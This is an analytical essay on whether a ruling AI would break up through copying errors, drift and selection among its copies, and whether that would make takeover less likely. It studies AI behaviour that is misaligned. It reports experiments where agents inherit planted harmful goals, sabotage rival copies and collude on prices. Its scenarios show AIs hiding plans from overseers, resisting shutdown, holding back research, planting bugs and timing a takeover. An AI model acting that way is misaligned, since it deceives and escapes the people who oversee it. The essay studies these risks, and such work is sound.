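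Error-correcting codes are more reliable than repeated storage and take less space. The Golay code stores 12 bits of data in 23 bits and can repair any three errors, because every 23-bit string is within three flips of exactly one encoded message. At the same error rate of one in a thousand, a block fails about nine times in a billion. Storing the 12 bits five times would take 60 bits and fail about 14 times as often.

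Perfect copying may be impossible, as the Nadjs argued, but a ruler only needs errors to be rare enough. Suppose it remakes a billion copies, each ten trillion bits long, every hour for a billion years. If each copying starts with a vote on every bit among 29 stored versions, and their errors are independent, the chance of even one wrong bit in all that time is below 1%.

This assumes that the vote-counting machinery never fails. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute reliably even when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. His method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and each component with many components working in parallel. Between steps, further components take majority votes among randomly chosen wires, which stops errors from building up. If parts fail independently and rarely enough, a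 calculation of $w$ operations can be done reliably with about a constant times $w \log w$ operations. The number of operations needed for each original one therefore only doubles when the calculation grows from a million operations to a trillion.

The engineer Alex Ellery proposes similar protection for self-replicating machines in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). He would give each probe several copies of its program, protect them with error-correcting codes, and put the control software in read-only memory so that the probe could not learn to depart from its instructions. He expects a mutation in such software to break the probe far more often than improve it.

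Ellery argues that probes would not evolve into the predators Forgan describes, because 24 generations are too few for a new species of probe to evolve. If every probe builds two more, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, enough for the whole galaxy. But this calculation ignores distance. If each probe flew only to a neighbouring star 5 light years away, a lineage would need about 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years. Error correction is the better defence, since it still works over that many generations.

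Ellery similarly answers Kowald that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as the designers like. This is true of copying the program, but Kowald's probes fail because their parts are badly made, which codes cannot fix.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery adds a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Human cells lose a little of each cap when they divide and usually stop after about 50 divisions. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022) describes a design in which a machine's memory would degrade once the machine reached its limit. Ellery finds that counters can fail as telomeres do in cancer, where cells rebuild them and keep dividing. A counter would still make defection harder, because with a limit of 24 generations, a lineage with an $R$ of 1.1 would have to disable it by the time the lineage had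 grown to only about ten defectors.

Ellery also mentions cutting off essential supplies, which would not work on a probe in another star system. A singleton confined to one star system could cut off supplies by keeping control of the only chip factories.

### What redundancy cannot correct

Like the vote among AIs that Finnveden and colleagues suggest, these methods work only against independent errors. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a single cause, such as a bug in the copying software, corrupts every stored version in the same way. The number of wrong results per million votes is then:

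| Stored versions | Independent errors only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 0.00004 | 1 |

Adding versions beyond the fifth has almost no effect. Different hardware and separately written software would make shared errors rarer, but the ruler would have to think of the possible causes in advance.

Manufacturing is another weak point. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that probes are limited by ageing materials and by the need to reproduce every step of a long manufacturing chain at the destination. Factories can measure parts against a digital design and scrap the bad ones, but measuring instruments wear out too. These faults could leave a ruler's distant outposts with slow or dead machines. They would produce disloyal machines only if the faulty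 hardware also corrupted the machines' programs faster than error-correcting codes could repair them.

Even an error that got past every check would rarely produce a defector, because it would have to change what the copy wants while leaving intact the abilities the copy needs to hide and multiply. Random damage to a complex program is much more likely to have no noticeable effect or to break something. The chance $u$ of a new defector would therefore be far below the chance of an uncorrected error, which a careful ruler can already make tiny with modest resources. Copying errors might still matter for an AI that skimped on checks to win a race, but for an established ruler they are a very weak basis for predicting a breakup, unless many copies share the same error.

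Accurate copying does not prevent changes that the system saves on purpose. If a worker learns to distrust the ruler and the system stores what it has learned, the codes will protect the disloyal version as well as they protected the loyal one. The defector's descendants would then inherit its goals almost without error, an advantage that cancer cells and Tierra's parasites lacked.

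## Whether values drift in what AI copies learn and pass on

A change in one copy's aims can reach other copies by four main routes. The copy can write notes that later copies read, send messages to copies running at the same time, produce text that someone uses to train another model, or help design a successor. All four allow inheritance, because the receiving copy may come to resemble the sender. Whether a route also allows unequal reproduction depends on what determines how far each change spreads. Researchers have tried all four on present language models, mostly by introducing a change deliberately and tracking where it spreads.

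### Drift during a long task

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied whether agents keep the goal they start with. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step. The researchers gave each agent a goal in its instructions and then exposed it to competing goals, sometimes over 100,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one). All the agents tended to drift more from their original goal when the task was long, required them to adapt and put pressure on them to change course.

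More recent agents resist drift better. The agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise its profits, and mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and did not correct it. An agent that would have kept to its goal alone can therefore drift when it takes over another agent's work. Agents in the simulation could inherit drift this way, but nothing gave drifting agents more successors than faithful ones.

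### Notes for later copies

Notes can connect copies that never run at the same time, and they survive a reset unless the system wipes them too. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sessions to test how well a bad goal passes from one agent to another through notes. In the first session, they altered the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to give the agent a goal its user would not want, but withheld whatever tool or permission it needed to act on that goal. In the second, an agent with an ordinary system prompt and an unrelated task inherited the first agent's notes and had the missing tool or permission.

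One of the goals was to freeze an innocent customer's bank account. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 7 of 8 second sessions, but in none of 8 when both agents had ordinary prompts. Across ten models and 20 scenarios, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it outright, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, and zero in the controls. These results mean that a loyal copy will quite often act on a disloyal copy's note. They don't indicate how often this would happen by itself, because Das and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour.

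Some goals also lasted a long time. For ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last. These sessions added many notes in eight of the ten, and in five of those eight the last agent still acted on the goal about as often as it could have. The other three goals were the most harmful. In two cases an agent in between recorded that the note looked planted or hostile, and in the third the note was lost among the others. The agents in between could add notes but not delete them, which made the goals easier to preserve than they would be in a system that let its copies delete notes.

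Replacing the model did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed a colleague's work in 2 of 8 runs when an earlier session of the same model had written the note, and in 8 of 8 runs when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. A ruler that upgraded its workers but kept the old workers' notes might therefore keep their goals too.

The second agents seem to have inherited something more like an order than a motive. They attempted the action in 72% of runs where the opportunity existed, but also in 32% of runs where it did not. An agent that wanted the result for itself would presumably have waited in those runs. The goals also did not include spreading. If every copy reads the same notebook, each note has the same number of readers whatever its content, so the notes are inherited but none reproduces more than another. That would change if copies rewrote some notes more often than others, or if the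 system prioritized the notes its copies used most.

### Messages that win converts

Messages can meet both conditions, because an idea that makes its holder talk about it will reach more copies than one that does not. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted such ideas in two kinds of population.

In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One agent's system prompt gave it an ideology and the drive to spread it, and it could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology at the end. When the ideology called for AI dominance over humans, some agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash converted, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did. Harmless ideas spread more easily. A group of Haiku agents took up the cause of whales and began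 writing code to translate whale calls.

In the second population, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Converts then met new agents, for up to ten steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea with a chance $p$ of converting each listener will tend to spread exponentially when each convert talks to more than $1/p$ others. The number of new converts per convert is the $R$ of the branching model. With a $p$ of 0.2 and ten conversations per convert, $R$ is 2. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. If the warning lowered $p$ to 0.005, $R$ would fall to 0.05.

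Several ideologies lost their original aims as agents passed them on, although the messages derived from them spread as well as before. One started as a doctrine of American dominance, but some steps later the agents were telling one another that they depended on a stable Linux system. Each agent had restated the message in its own words and mixed it with its default instructions, which usually made it milder.

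A lineage of defectors held together by persuasion would have the same difficulty. When the researchers selected ideologies for preserving their content as well as for spreading, some of the most successful contained instructions for each convert to copy the text word for word. But this selection was deliberate, and a language model rewrote the most successful versions in each generation. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment can spread through interaction alone, without crafted messages, and warns that small shifts could compound across hundreds or thousands of agents.

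### Training on another copy's outputs

If a ruler trains new copies on the work of old ones, a change can pass into their weights without appearing in any text an inspector could read. This is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They prompted a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no mention of them.

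Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model from the Qwen family. They did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models, so it would matter most in a population of near-copies. The 2026 paper argues that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, a ruler could avoid the problem by training its copies another way. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it does this training, so the GPT results are harder to explain.

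The transfer is easier to explain when the training text is about the model itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) started from a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The researchers then trained a clean GPT-4.1 on that model's descriptions of itself. The clean model went on to show misalignment at a slightly higher rate than the source model, mostly in its actions rather than its stated views. Training on self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no comparable effect.

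A copy whose values have changed can pass them on through training only if somebody chooses its output as training material. Training therefore allows values to be inherited, and selection occurs when the ruler uses some measure of success to choose which copies' output to train on.

### Selection that experimenters build in

Selection among copies of one model can change their behaviour within 25 rounds, even if none of them is trying to win. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the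 experimenters replaced it with a new one, using a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the money.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were expensive and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens were expensive. In a third set of runs, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That increase was not statistically significant, but it might mean that rewording favours careful prompts. If so, selection in the token market lowered accuracy despite that bias.

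The collapse occurred because agents that used fewer tokens survived longer. At the start, the average agent in the token market used 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round, so it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. At the final average of 160 tokens, it would have lasted until the 17th. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. This never happened in the random runs.

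These survivors are defectors of a sort, since they survived by giving mostly useless answers. Yet they had no wish to survive, and the careful and careless agents ran on the same model weights. The result supports Boudry's argument in Quillette that the outcome of selection depends on its pressures. A ruler that charged its copies for computing time and never checked their answers could select for carelessness throughout its workforce.

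Rewarding individual wealth does not always make agents more selfish. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which a donor can give up resources to benefit a partner. After each of ten generations, they discarded the poorer half, and new agents devised strategies using the survivors' advice. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. These models are old. The study also lacked a control like the random runs above, so the changes could come from how each model rewrites advice rather than from which agents survived.

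Successor design can combine inheritance and unequal reproduction in the same way. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, repeatedly picks some as parents and has them modify their own code to produce new agents. It adds some of these to the archive and discards the rest. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed, so an agent cannot change them to get more descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent partly by the success of all its descendants.

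*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In a singleton, this would give a defector a much better opportunity, because it could change how all its successors are made and perhaps weaken the tests they have to pass. But these systems are built to perform better on tasks. They are evidence that self-modifying lineages can exist and improve, but not that their goals become more selfish.

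Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect such lineages to become dangerous. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their claim that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape the control. The claim is right about the direction of selection, but variants with such traits will spread only if evading the control raises their $R$ above 1.

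No published study appears to show value drift, spread and selection for defection all arising unprompted in a deployed population of AIs. The nearest case comes from testing at OpenAI in 2026, where agents in separate runs used an improvised message board to share methods and encourage one another in a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that such groups will tend to become more ambitious, since agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more, and that attempts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent ones. This would be selection for defection if it happened. Anderson grants that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and that the group never moved beyond its modest goal of getting the answers to its tests.

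### Do copies cooperate more easily?

People who doubt that a singleton would break up can point out that copies of one model, unlike the citizens of a state, share their dispositions. The largest recent demonstration is encouraging for them. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. One agent led, and the other 999 helped by claiming tasks and sharing notes through a common database.

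An earlier project on the same theorem failed at first because the agents lost track of each other's work, and a better shared platform solved the problem. Those agents wanted the same thing but failed to coordinate, like the two selves in the game with the red and green buttons. However, the 1,000 agents had a single goal, worked for little more than a day and could add to the finished proof only what the checker accepted, so a defector would have had little to gain.

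Copies of the same model can still sabotage one another when they have different goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies went through a phase of sabotage, in which they locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

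Tivy's account of factions did not explain how subagents would come to care about their own projects. In this experiment, an assigned task was enough, without any selection. But the truces suggest that capable copies can recognise this kind of conflict. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions. An AI ruler could also tell its copies in advance which goal takes priority, which the experimenters deliberately did not do.

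Games between models give only weak support to the idea that copies favour one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how often 16 models cooperated with themselves and with other models. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with themselves, or less often. Models could cooperate less with others without recognising their own copies. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will keep cooperating with itself if it starts by cooperating, and will cooperate less with a partner that defects.

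Similarity also makes copies fail together. Anthropic found this in repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, where each copy does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The copies settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. When copies had to share a job queue with limited capacity and could not otherwise coordinate, they flooded it, in one run making 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Such a population might collapse without any one type having spread through it.

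Cooperation among copies does not necessarily benefit the ruler. Between three and eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, played a pricing game with a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched prices by watching a public list. Copies that cooperate this easily against customers might also cooperate easily against the ruler. Anderson expects failures of this kind to be sudden, because a situation that turns one copy against its instructions is likely to turn many others at once. If they then pursued the same aim, they would be more likely to replace the ruler than to divide its territory.

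### From present models to an AI ruler

Today's AI agents are more gullible than an AI ruler's copies would need to be. Developers train them to follow instructions, and Anthropic notes that the agents have had little exposure to sources that try to exploit them. A ruler could train its copies to treat notes and messages as evidence rather than orders. But the copies would still need to learn from one another, so the ruler could not make them ignore what other copies wrote.

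Capability seems to help, though unevenly. In a test where one of four sources lied, Mythos 5 kept choosing well about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, each member of a group of four held facts that the others needed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the best option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Both skills would be useful for policing, which requires a copy to doubt a plausible report and listen to a lone dissenter. But Anthropic also found that its most capable models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so a more capable copy can do more damage before it reconsiders.

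The deeper difference is whether an AI's goals are in its instructions or its weights. Das, Papadopoulos and Pilgrim, each working with colleagues, changed what agents did by changing text and left the weights alone. Their results therefore apply best to a ruler whose copies have frozen weights and take their goals from instructions. If the goals are in the weights, a hostile note might mislead the copies without changing what they want. If the copies also keep learning as they work, the experiments on training are a better guide, but there are fewer of them, and they cover only deliberate training on selected text. None follows a population of copies that learn continually and train one another for many generations.

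A system that could study and redesign itself might close some of these routes. It could repeat the experiments on its own copies, including runs that replace copies at random to separate selection from other kinds of change, and it could alter whatever made a copy susceptible. But it would also have more to protect, because a defector might redesign any part that the system could. Because a copy can pick up drift from another's record, a ruler would have to test its copies both with the records they would inherit and from a clean start.

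The experiments are also too small to reveal rare defectors. In the work by Das and colleagues, no control run led to the planted goal. If they ran eight controls for each combination of ten models and 20 scenarios, they had 1,600 control runs. Even if those runs were independent, finding no cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 530. At that rate, a billion copies would include almost two million defectors. To show that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a case, which a ruler with a billion copies could easily do.

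## Whether breakup would make an AI takeover less likely

For one AI to rule the world lastingly, AIs have to take control from humans, one power has to come out on top, and that power has to keep its position. The chance of all this is a product:

$$P(\text{takeover}) \times P(\text{one ruler} \mid \text{takeover}) \times P(\text{rule lasts} \mid \text{one ruler})$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 20%, 50% and 80%, so their product is 8%. Someone who accepts the argument from internal selection might cut the 80% to 10%, which would lower the product to 1%. But the chance of a takeover would still be 20%, so humans would be just as likely to lose control.

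Bostrom treats whether a singleton will form and whether it will last as separate questions. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually, but writes only that it might then be stable for ever. Beren's doubts about whether a singleton will form are mostly about rivals. He asks how far they lag behind the leader, whether the leader can double its abilities in much less time than that lag, and whether it can cripple them before they catch up. These questions don't depend on whether the leader's copies turn on one another.

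Selection among the AI's copies could therefore make a takeover less likely only if the AI broke up before taking over, or if it foresaw the breakup and held back. Otherwise, selection could directly affect only how long the AI's rule lasted.

### Falling apart before winning

Assume that an AI faces a constant risk of breakup from the moment it starts its bid for power. If its mean lifetime is $\tau$ and the takeover needs a time $t$, the chance that it is still united at the end is $e^{-t/\tau}$. For a takeover that needs one year:

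| Mean lifetime | Attempts that outlast the takeover |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% |
| 10 years | 90% |
| 1 year | 37% |
| 5 weeks | about 1 in 22,000 |

With a mean lifetime of 100 years, fewer than 1% of these AIs would still be united after 500 years. Breakup could therefore be almost certain within a few centuries and still stop only one takeover in a hundred. For breakup to stop half of them, the mean lifetime would have to be no more than about 1.4 times the length of the takeover.

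If the risk of breakup falls over time, as the lock-in literature expects, early failure is more common for any given mean lifetime. But for many takeovers to fail, the mean lifetime would still have to be short or the early risk very high.

Some goals would take an AI much longer to achieve. Beren points out that one AI could end up with most of the reachable universe without destroying its rivals, if it kept them from launching self-replicating probes until its own had settled distant galaxies. He thinks this would take at least thousands of years. An AI with a mean lifetime of 100 years has about one chance in 22,000 of enforcing such a ban for even a thousand years. Breakup is a serious obstacle to that project, but humans would have lost control of the Earth long before the project failed.

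### Which clock

The five weeks in the table are about 100 years of subjective time for an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human. If that is its mean lifetime, a takeover that needs one calendar year lasts ten mean lifetimes, and almost no attempt survives.

Takeover scenarios typically involve AIs that run much faster than humans. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so they experience about a year every week. Its successor, Agent-5, experiences a century in six months, which is 200 times human speed. The company starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and by the end of December humans have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. Those two months are about 33 years for Agent-5. If such AIs stayed united for a mean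 of 100 subjective years, 72% would still be united at that point. But the AI in charge does not kill most humans until mid-2030, roughly 500 subjective years after Agent-5's start if the speed stays the same, and fewer than 1% would still be united by then. The answer therefore also depends on which event counts as the end of the takeover.

People who use the fast clock assume that the causes of division in an AI occur in proportion to how much it thinks. That is plausible if copies change mainly by learning and reflecting. But a figure like 100 years usually comes from human empires, which collapse partly because rulers die, heirs quarrel and harvests fail. Faster thought would not make such events more frequent, and some of them have no equivalent among copies. Anyone who applies the figure to an AI therefore has to explain which causes of collapse would also affect an AI.

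If selection causes the breakup, the time it takes should be measured in generations, where a generation is one round in which copies pass on their learned state. In the earlier example of a billion copies, with 1,000 new defectors per generation and an $R$ of 1.1, defectors become the majority after about 114 generations. This takes less than four months if copies pass on what they have learned every day, and nine and a half years if they do so once a month. At the monthly rate, a one-year takeover ends with only about 21,000 defectors among the billion. The AI can choose the interval, though a longer one slows its learning, and thinking faster does not force it to choose a shorter one.

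Redesign has a different timescale. Beren notes that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, which allows two to four successors a year however fast the AI thinks. Methods that change an AI without retraining it would be quicker.

Speed can also shorten the takeover. If every step consisted of thinking, an AI that ran 1,000 times faster would finish 1,000 times sooner, so it would have no more subjective time in which to divide than a slower AI. Running faster adds subjective time only when the copies must wait for something slow, such as a new factory, a training run or an election. The AI could pause most of them during the wait, since a paused copy doesn't learn or drift.

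Salib raises a different worry about speed, which is that an AI moved to much faster hardware might develop priorities that conflict with its old ones. He compares it to a very fast emulation of a human brain, which would face different trade-offs and opportunities from the original person and would find the slow world hard to deal with. If he is right, speeding up itself causes drift, but the copies running at the new speed might all drift in the same direction, which would change the AI's goals without dividing it.

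None of these measures of time fits every cause of breakup. The claim that a fast AI would divide before it had won holds only if faster thinking speeds up the cause of breakup but not the takeover, and if the AI keeps its copies running and learning despite the risk of breakup.

### Unity during the rise

An AI may be least united while it is still competing with rivals for power, because it then has little time to check how it is changing. Finnveden and colleagues say that AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop than human-level AI, so they do not claim that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as human-level AI exists.

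In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3, an earlier system, make some effort to give Agent-4 the goals OpenBrain wants. They fail for much the same reasons as the company's employees. They cannot judge well enough whether they have succeeded, and the people in charge won't give up performance for safety. Agent-4's goals then keep shifting as its training continues. A single copy does not mind being shut down, since this happens all the time. But the collective and medium-sized groups of copies within it try to preserve themselves and gain influence, partly because groups that do not try tend to lose out to those that do. Those groups could become factions, though in the story they never do.

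A divided AI is also easier to expose while humans are still in charge. If each of 300,000 copies independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the plan to its overseers, the chance that none did would be about 5%. The plan could be exposed this way without any selection among the copies, since one copy with different aims is enough. But copies of one system are unlikely to be independent, and a warning helps only if people act on it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway.

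Other features of the rise would help keep the copies united. A takeover that lasts a few months leaves little time for a rare kind of defector to multiply. The copies also have a common enemy, because human overseers who discovered the plot could shut down or retrain all of them. A faction that wanted more for itself would do better to wait until the humans had lost. Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that politics turns inward as outside competition weakens, which suggests that the copies would turn on each other after the takeover.

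Human overseers may even help keep the copies united. A company that watches its computing bill and retrains systems that stop being useful would tend to remove a copy that diverted resources to multiplying itself. It would be less likely to remove a copy that worked well and shared the collective's hidden aims. Human oversight during the AI's rise could therefore suppress the defectors that would have split it, while leaving the takeover plan intact.

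### An AI that distrusts its successors

An AI could also foresee this breakup and decide not to attempt a takeover. Salib makes the fullest argument of this kind, that AIs may refuse to improve themselves until they can align the improved AI, although it concerns self-improvement rather than takeover.

An AI could not align a successor just by training it on the same objective. Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded in training for making paper clips and learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a better system on the same objective. The new system discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips than its predecessor, but from the predecessor's point of view it wastes steel. Something similar happened in an experiment that rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. Chests outnumbered keys during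 training, so the AI learned to collect every key. It kept doing so even when half of the keys were useless.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself and aligning what it builds. He expects them to come in that order because nearly everybody can understand why a misaligned successor would be dangerous, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody had solved alignment when he wrote in 2024. Self-improvement would therefore stall at roughly human level until AIs solved alignment. He adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, humans would probably solve it soon too. His prediction is about what AIs would choose, so human-driven progress does not refute it.

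*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues by contrast that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts this benefit but thinks the danger of self-improvement outweighs it until the AI can control the result.

The AI might quickly learn to control the result. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, Agent-4 solves Salib's problem within about a month. It has conflicting drives and cannot tell which are its real goals, so it instead builds Agent-5 around one aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. It also learns to understand its own circuits and rewrites much of the network as readable code. Until then, it secretly holds back research that would lead to its replacement, as Salib would expect.

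Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds this too fast. He intuitively estimates a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align a successor well enough in a month, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. If it did not believe so, he gives a 58.2% chance that it would delay its successor by three months or more. Together these figures imply about a 46% chance of a long delay. They also imply at least a 14% chance that Agent-4 would wrongly believe it had succeeded. In that case the deterrent would fail, Agent-4 would build a disloyal successor, and humans would face a takeover by Agent-5 on its own behalf rather than Agent-4's.

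A delay of three months may not prevent a takeover either, because OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Gatlen expects such pressure to force Agent-4 to go ahead eventually, even if it hasn't solved the problem. Humans have set a precedent by continuing to build more capable AI despite the warnings. One of the main reasons companies give is that their competitors would continue anyway.

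Salib hopes that AIs would coordinate better than humans, partly because they could show one another their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. There would also be very few AIs capable of self-improvement at first. He adds that the race may be easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because it may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. But humans would still be racing, and Salib suggests that AIs might stop them by corrupting their data, planting bugs and producing false results. That could prevent humans from creating a superintelligence, but AIs would have secretly taken control of the direction of AI research, which is itself a partial loss of human control.

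An AI that fears its successors can still be dangerous. It may not need to improve itself to take over, since Salib allows that millions of human-level copies working together could amount to a superintelligence. The fear can also make it act sooner, because waiting is also risky if humans are about to replace it with a system whose goals it doesn't share.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that humans replace it before then. Its successor would also have a 40% chance of taking over. If successors share its goals half the time, the chance that its goals win after a year's wait is

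$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 22\%$$

so it should wait. If successors share its goals only a tenth of the time, waiting gives 7.6%, and an AI that cares only about getting its goals into power should strike now. Distrust has made it act earlier. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario that departs from *AI 2027*, explores such a case, on the view that Agent-4 might plausibly resist if OpenBrain tried to shut it down.

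An early attempt could still be good for humans. In this example, the chance that some AI takes over is 40% if the first one waits, but only 10% if it strikes at once and a failed attempt would persuade people to stop. If people would carry on after a failure, the next system also gets a chance, and the total rises to 46%.

An AI might also make a deal with humans. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over and can expect more capable systems to make them obsolete. Such an AI cannot count on its successors sharing its goals, and would find it hard to secretly align them with those goals. So it may do better to accept payment from humans for revealing its misalignment and helping to make later systems safe. In this case, distrust between generations of AI does reduce the risk of takeover, if the AI believes humans will pay.

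These replies are mostly about successors, and the deterrent is even weaker for copies. An AI that expects its rule to break up in a century may prefer a century in power to deletion next month, and even after a breakup, some of the pieces may still pursue part of what it wanted. The prospect of eventual breakup would give it a reason not to attempt a takeover only if it cared a great deal about the distant future and had a decent alternative.

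### One AI or several

Breakup could make rule by one AI much less likely without making humans any more likely to stay in control. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30%, made up of 20% for rule by a single AI and 10% for rule by several. If internal conflict cuts the chance of rule by a single AI to 10%, and every failed singleton leaves several AIs in charge, the chance of rule by several rises to 20% and the total stays at 30%. If humans instead regain control in a quarter of the failures, the total falls to 27.5%. Breakup reduces the total only when it returns power to humans. If a single lineage of defectors replaced the singleton, there would still be one ruler.

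Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about alignment. If people keep building more AIs, and more capable ones, without learning to align them, the likely alternative to stable institutions is a world run by misaligned AIs rather than the human world carrying on as usual. The failure that makes an AI's copies unreliable could also make every other AI unreliable.

Several AIs can also take over together. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI have different goals but agree to support each other against humans, who think the deal is a peace treaty between their countries. The AIs then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and replace themselves with it step by step while each side monitors the other. If one side tried to cheat when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight all of its rival's machines and the 30% of its own that already ran Consensus-1.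 The factions of a broken-up singleton could reunite by a similar method if they could agree on terms.

Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could manage it. The weaker one could not tell whether the stronger one was cheating, and extracting and combining their values might take too long. He suggests a lottery as a simpler bargain. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10% chance of its rival winning. Both would gain from a lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance of survival and its rival 20%. If humans would regain control whenever both AIs were destroyed, the lottery would raise the chance of AI rule from 50% to 100%. Gatlen sees no obvious way to enforce it. In this example, humans are protected only if the AIs fail to make peace, and dividing the AIs does not guarantee that they will fail.

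Many AIs could also come to rule without plotting to. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He says any of three conditions could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The breakup of a singleton removes the first. Humans who survived the breakup might then gradually lose their influence to AIs that compete with one another.

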